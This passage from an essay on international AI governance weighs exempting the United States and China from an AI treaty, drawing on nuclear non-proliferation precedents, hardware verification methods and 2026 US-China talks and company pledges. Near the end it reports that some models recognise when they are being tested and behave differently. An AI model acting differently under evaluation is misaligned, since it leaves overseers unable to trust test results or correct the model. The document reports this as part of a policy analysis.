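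The best argument for exemption is that the leading powers can block any agreement. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out about nine-tenths of the computing power and most of the companies it was meant to restrain. In 1968 the superpowers accepted a treaty that exempted them, and their pressure was then a major reason other states complied. Two exempt AI powers might enforce limits on the rest of the world just as vigorously, which would be quite valuable if the main danger is the spread of AI.

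Some people would also prefer a weaker enforcer. A body that could switch off any data centre in the world would be very powerful, and if it relied on its own AI systems, it might fail in ways that its staff did not understand. If the United States and China kept systems that it could not touch, they could stop it if it went wrong or if somebody took control of it, but either could also defy it when it was right. Nobody has tested how such an enforcer would behave, so the value of this safeguard depends on whether one fears the enforcer more than the companies it would police, and by how much.

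A narrow enforcer would also be cheaper and could start sooner. The IAEA's first rules covered only small reactors, and Belfield uses that history to argue that an AI agency could begin modestly too. But the IAEA's system later expanded mostly in states without nuclear weapons, while the exempt states gave up very little. If an AI enforcer began with an exemption, it might be just as hard to remove.

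### The case against

The calculation already accounts for the main objection, that most of the danger may be in the exempt states. If it is, the enforcer's clean reports from other states would be accurate but nearly irrelevant, as the IAEA's reports on Soreq are to the question of Israel's bombs.

Exempting the leading powers could also make their advantage permanent. A nuclear arsenal gives a state a lasting advantage, but a second state needs only a modest arsenal to deter the first. An AI lead may grow, because a company can use its best system to help build the next one. If a treaty kept every other country below a fixed limit while two states kept advancing, it would allow the gap between those two and the rest to widen each year. Non-nuclear states under the NPT could at least hope that the five nuclear-weapon states would disarm. It's not obvious what the equivalent promise would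 be for AI, since no state would want to give up a technology that by then ran its hospitals and economy.

Other governments might therefore refuse to join, depending on what they would lose by refusing. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offered AI chips. A government that depends on foreign chips would probably sign, for the same reason that Japan accepted safeguards. Gomes argues, however, that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips, unmonitored providers and downloaded models. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled advanced chips worth at least $160 million in seven months.

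Governments with their own chip industries would have less to lose by refusing. The nuclear record suggests that resentment matters most when a regime later asks its members for more. The IAEA relied on its 1971 safeguards for two decades before it needed the Additional Protocol. An AI enforcer might need new powers every year, and each request would give an unhappy member another chance to refuse.

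The leading powers might not want the bargain either. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could deter each other, and both worried about West Germany. On AI, the United States and China now worry mainly about each other. A deal to leave each other alone and police countries such as Brazil and France would do little for either.

### Mutual checks, expiry dates and equal rules

If the two leaders worry most about each other, they could inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Under the table's invented figures, this would remove about half of the frontier risk but almost none of the risk from spread. If the two also supported an enforcer elsewhere that covered 90 per cent, the remaining risk would fall to 46 per cent in the frontier case and 14 per cent in the spread case. Either government could end the arrangement if relations soured, as Russia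 did, so mutual inspections would be most likely to collapse in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

It would also need measurements that both sides trust. Ansari sorted 20 ways of checking AI hardware by how close they are to use, and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters on power lines can already show that a site is running a very large computation, but they cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that reads power and network patterns has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but only where the operator was not trying to deceive it. Meters inside the chip, which would count operations directly, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if work began in 2027, they would not be common before the middle of 2032, and perhaps not until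 2035.

Hatz's review includes a more hopeful view from Baker, who studied nuclear verification. Baker argues that checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments start developing the methods early. Ansari suggests that hardware should show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, but need not be tamper-proof.

The leaders' exemption could lapse after a few years unless the other members renewed it. The NPT's members had a weaker version of this check until they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The term would have to be short, because if training computation kept doubling every six months, it would grow about sixteenfold in two years and a thousandfold in five. The leaders would also need to lose something when the term ended. Otherwise they would carry on as before, and the other members would have to choose between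 accepting that and ending a treaty that also restrained their neighbours.

Equal rules with protected secrets look most promising where the danger comes from the most advanced AI, though the leading powers would have to accept the most under them. Every state would accept the same limits and the same checks, and the enforcer would learn only whether each site had stayed within the limits, as with the Trilateral Initiative's machines for checking plutonium. Belfield describes coded queries that would do much the same for chips. He would let inspectors examine only a random sample of racks, to see whether anyone had interfered with the monitoring.

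Military work would be the hard part. Euratom safeguards exclude material that France has set aside for defence, which is tolerable because they were never meant to limit French bombs. If an AI treaty excluded defence data centres, a government could run prohibited training on a military base. The treaty could keep details such as a model's weights and training data from inspectors, but it would have to let them check military sites. The American law that restricts chemical weapons inspections shows how hard it would be to win that concession.

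Nuclear inspectors can find specks of uranium on a wall, but Rost notes that tests of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability without being able to prove that one is absent. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. No rule about access would solve these problems. An enforcer could therefore verify the size of a training run with much more confidence than the safety of the resulting model, which is a good reason to write the rules about training runs.

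### What governments and companies have agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to any inspections. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. The texts are almost identical, and neither defines an incident, but the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government uses "AI".

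That definition will be hard to write. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

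Follow-up has been modest. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, by the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but that they announced no breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to AI technology, and China had threatened to retaliate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

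At home, the American government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

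Two developers have gone a little further. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

These pledges resemble the voluntary offers of the nuclear-weapon states in that the inspected party has no duty to grant access and can withdraw it. Evaluators who work inside a company may see much more than an IAEA inspector who counts casks in a store. But the pledges are legally weaker, because a nuclear-weapon state must give notice before it withdraws material from safeguards, while a company may revise its policy at any time. Rost describes the same weakness in Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models only when developers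 agree.

President Johnson's 1967 offer took 13 years to become an inspection agreement. The companies' promises do not commit their government to a similar offer or agreement, and they do not bind Chinese developers.
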